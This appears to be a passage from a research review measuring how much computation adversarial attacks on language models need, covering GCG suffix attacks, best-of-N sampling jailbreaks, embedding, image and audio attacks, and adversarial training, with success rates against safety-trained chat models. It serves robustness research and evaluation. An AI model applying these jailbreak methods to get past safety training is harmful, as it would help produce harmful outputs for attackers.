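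*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts the standard configuration of 500 steps, with 512 candidates each, at 256,000 queries per suffix. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that such attacks typically need more than 100,000 calls to the model. They revived PGD by relaxing the text into continuous values during the search and limiting the error this causes. Their attack achieved the same results up to ten times faster.

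### Attack compute before and after adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how attack success grows with computation. They turned language models into classifiers, for example of spam, so that every answer was clearly right or wrong. The models came from the Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion) families. Another task tested whether Qwen2.5 models refuse harmful requests.

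The attacks were GCG with a ten-token suffix and 128 candidates per step, the gradient-free attack BEAST, and random tokens. Attack success is the share of correctly handled inputs that the attack makes the model get wrong.

Success rose smoothly with computation for all model sizes and attacks. Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines of the form

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attack's computation, and a and b are constants. The odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), are then proportional to κ^a. If a is 1, doubling the computation raises success from 10% to 18%, or from 90% to 95%. The gains shrink near the top, but the fitted curve never levels off below 100%. Many image classifiers behave differently, with a large share of images surviving however long PGD runs.

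Adversarial training made attacks succeed less often, but their success rate still rose with attack compute. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute per email succeeded on 50% of emails before adversarial training and less than 10% afterwards. The adversarial training used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, about ten times as much as the attack on a single email.

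The odds of success fell from 1 to less than 1/9. If the slope a stayed the same, an attacker would need more than 9^(1/a) times as much computation to get back to a 50% success rate, which is more than 9 times as much for a slope of 1 and more than 81 times for a slope of 0.5. The number of extra steps depends heavily on the slope, which differs between models and tasks.

Where only a longer attack broke an input, adversarial training had slowed the search but not removed every successful suffix. Inputs that survived 128 steps of GCG may have had no successful suffix left, or one that a longer attack would have found. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Howe and colleagues had to lengthen the training attack from 8 to 64 steps over the rounds, because an attack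 of fixed length soon found hardly anything. The trained models were also robust to 128-step attacks.

Training on a weak attack helped much less. Random-suffix training lowered GCG's success rate against small models only from above 95% to below 75%. Robustness also depended on where the attack placed its tokens, and no model trained on suffixes reliably resisted the same kind of attack at the start of the prompt.

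Larger Pythia models needed more attack steps for the same success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so the total compute for an attack still increased with size. For any one model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to maintain a 2% success rate. This balance shifted towards the defender as model size increased.

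A small test budget can also exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared two search budgets for attacks on a document retrieval model. The smaller budget allowed up to 128 steps with 64 candidates each, and the larger allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates each. This made the larger budget 16 times the size of the smaller one in total candidates. Adversarial training appeared to reduce attack success much more under the smaller budget.

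### Short attacks on chat models

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plotted success against computation for ten models, using at most ten GCG steps. Each step replaces one token of a 20-token suffix, so at least half of the suffix never changed. An attack this short can explore only some of the suffixes that the 20-token limit allows, much like an image attack that doesn't meet the reach condition.

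Even so, ten steps reached 99% success on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 73% on the 7-billion-parameter one. Reaching 50% success took 20 times as much computation on the larger model. Since that model has about 15 times as many parameters, most of the increase comes from the extra computation in each step, not from a longer search.

Safety training did not always make models harder to attack. On the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the success rate after ten steps was 100% before any such training, fell to 31% after training on example answers, then rose to 52% and 54% after two later stages. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was easier to break with GCG than the original (67% compared with 36%), but harder to break with an attack that rewrites prompts in ordinary language. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the use of natural-language prompts in the safety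 training.

One curve levelled off early, for suffixes optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tested on Qwen3-8B. They worked for only 15% of requests, and most of that success came within the first few steps. Extra computation may stop helping much sooner when an attack is optimised on a different model from the one being tested.

### Another step or another sample

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the next. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, asked whether an attacker should improve the prompt further or sample more replies. One GCG step took about as much computation as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens. They tested 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

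| Model | 5 steps, 1 reply | 5 steps, 50 replies | 250 steps, 1 reply | 250 steps, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a defence | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting a harmful answer | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

Generating 50 replies takes about as much compute as half a step. On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps with 50 replies succeeded more often than 250 steps with one reply, using about a forty-fifth of the compute. Fifty replies without any suffix also reached 46% success, so the first five steps had apparently added little. Generating 1,000 replies without a suffix reached only 65%. On the specially trained Llama 2 model, adding only steps or only replies helped little, but adding both raised success to 52%.

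The number of sampled replies also changed which model looked more robust. After 250 steps, Gemma looked more robust than Llama 3.1 with one reply but less robust with 50. Across their experiments, Beyer and colleagues found that sampling more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation, or reduced the computation needed for the same success rate by up to a factor of 100.

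For one fixed prompt, repeated samples follow the same formula as random restarts. For the average over many prompts, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which tests many random variations of each prompt, fitted a power law:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b is 0.3 and 100 attempts succeed on half of the prompts, 1,000 attempts succeed on about 71% and 10,000 on about 84%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes these curves to averaging over problems with unequal success rates.

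*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the law is exact and argues that an apparent speed-up at large N can come from using a finite set of prompts. Extrapolating from a few hundred attempts is therefore risky, because the rarest successes determine how the curve continues.

Starting the search from new points has given mixed results. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested GCG on a model defended against hidden instructions in its input. Random starts did not change the success rate, while starts based on an earlier success raised it from 6% to 16%. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, divided 500 steps among many short runs and raised success from 43.7% to 78.7%, though part of the gain came from a new rule for choosing among the results.

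### Attacks on embeddings, images and sound

An attacker who can edit the embeddings directly doesn't have to choose among whole tokens, so gradient steps work much as they do on pixels. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) in effect uses PGD without the projection, taking signed steps on all the attacked embeddings at once with no limit on the size of the change.

These attacks are stronger than attacks on text, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that they need full access to the model and do not transfer directly to other models. Users who can only send text cannot carry them out.

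In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's o1 reasoning models by optimizing embedding vectors directly, though they called this kind of attacker unrealistic. Without a limit on the vectors' length, the success rate soon approached 100% as they attacked more embeddings, and the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times their normal length. Capping the length made the search harder and somewhat unstable, so the researchers were less sure that a stronger attack would fail. On nearly all tasks, the attack succeeded less often when the model reasoned for longer.

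Models that accept images allow ordinary PGD within a fixed radius. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, counted the steps needed to make three such models give a chosen wrong answer, averaging over three questions about each of four images:

| Adversarial training | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.7 steps | 6.2 steps |
| light, at a radius of 2/255 | 18.8 steps | 6.7 steps |
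| heavy, at a radius of 8/255 | no success in 100 steps | 25.4 steps |

The heavily trained model may have had no adversarial example within the smaller radius. Within the larger one, the attack succeeded but took four times as many steps as on the untrained model. If the step size of 0.1 refers to brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, three steps would cover the larger radius. Distance alone would then not explain why the attack took 25 steps, so the search itself was probably harder.

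However, ε = 64/255 is eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and in one case the attack visibly turned a ball into a cube. Repeating an instruction to trust the accompanying text five times raised the step count for the heavily trained model to 63.2, but hardly changed it for the untrained one.

Gradient attacks on audio inputs can take more steps. *SPIRIT* (2025) reports that they needed 400 to 700 steps on one speech model and 600 to 800 on another to reach 80% success. Attacks with larger step sizes failed more often.

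### Comparing the budgets with those for images

Counting forward and backward passes separately, as AttackBench does, gives roughly these budgets per input:

| Attack | Steps | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on an image, 100×20 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| AutoAttack on an image | 1,900, plus 5,000 evaluations by Square Attack | at least 8,800 |
| GCG, Ehghaghi and colleagues | 10 | 1,300 |
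| GCG, longest run by Howe and colleagues | 128 | 16,600 |
| GCG, standard configuration | 500 | 257,000 |
| PGD on the MNIST model with logit squeezing, 200×10,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

A standard GCG step takes as many passes as 257 PGD steps, so 500 steps is a far larger budget for text than for images. Each pass through a model with billions of parameters also takes much more computation than one through a small image classifier. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticises plain success rates because they don't distinguish a 500-step attack from a single rewriting of a prompt.

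Programming details affect the results of text attacks too. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) found that how a program converts text to tokens significantly changes GCG's measured success. Most toolkits also evaluate only one final candidate, which hides how quickly the attack progressed.

Text has no equivalent of a small ε that keeps the meaning unchanged. Most tests limit suffix length instead, but ten added tokens can change a text's meaning. Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks so that a suffix could not alter the correct answer, and checked samples by hand for the others. Success curves for suffixes of 10 and 20 tokens apply to different limits, as curves for two values of ε do.

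It is also harder to judge whether an attack on a chat model succeeded. An image classifier's prediction either matches the label or doesn't, but a chat model's reply may open cooperatively and still be vague, incomplete or harmless. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the replies, and Zaremba and colleagues found that even people often disagree on how to judge them.

A judge's mistakes add up when it labels many replies to each request. If it wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful, independently each time, a model that always refuses would appear broken on 1% of requests after one reply and on 39% after 50. Repeated sampling with an unreliable judge can therefore understate robustness as well as overstate it, whereas a weak attack on an image classifier can only overstate it.
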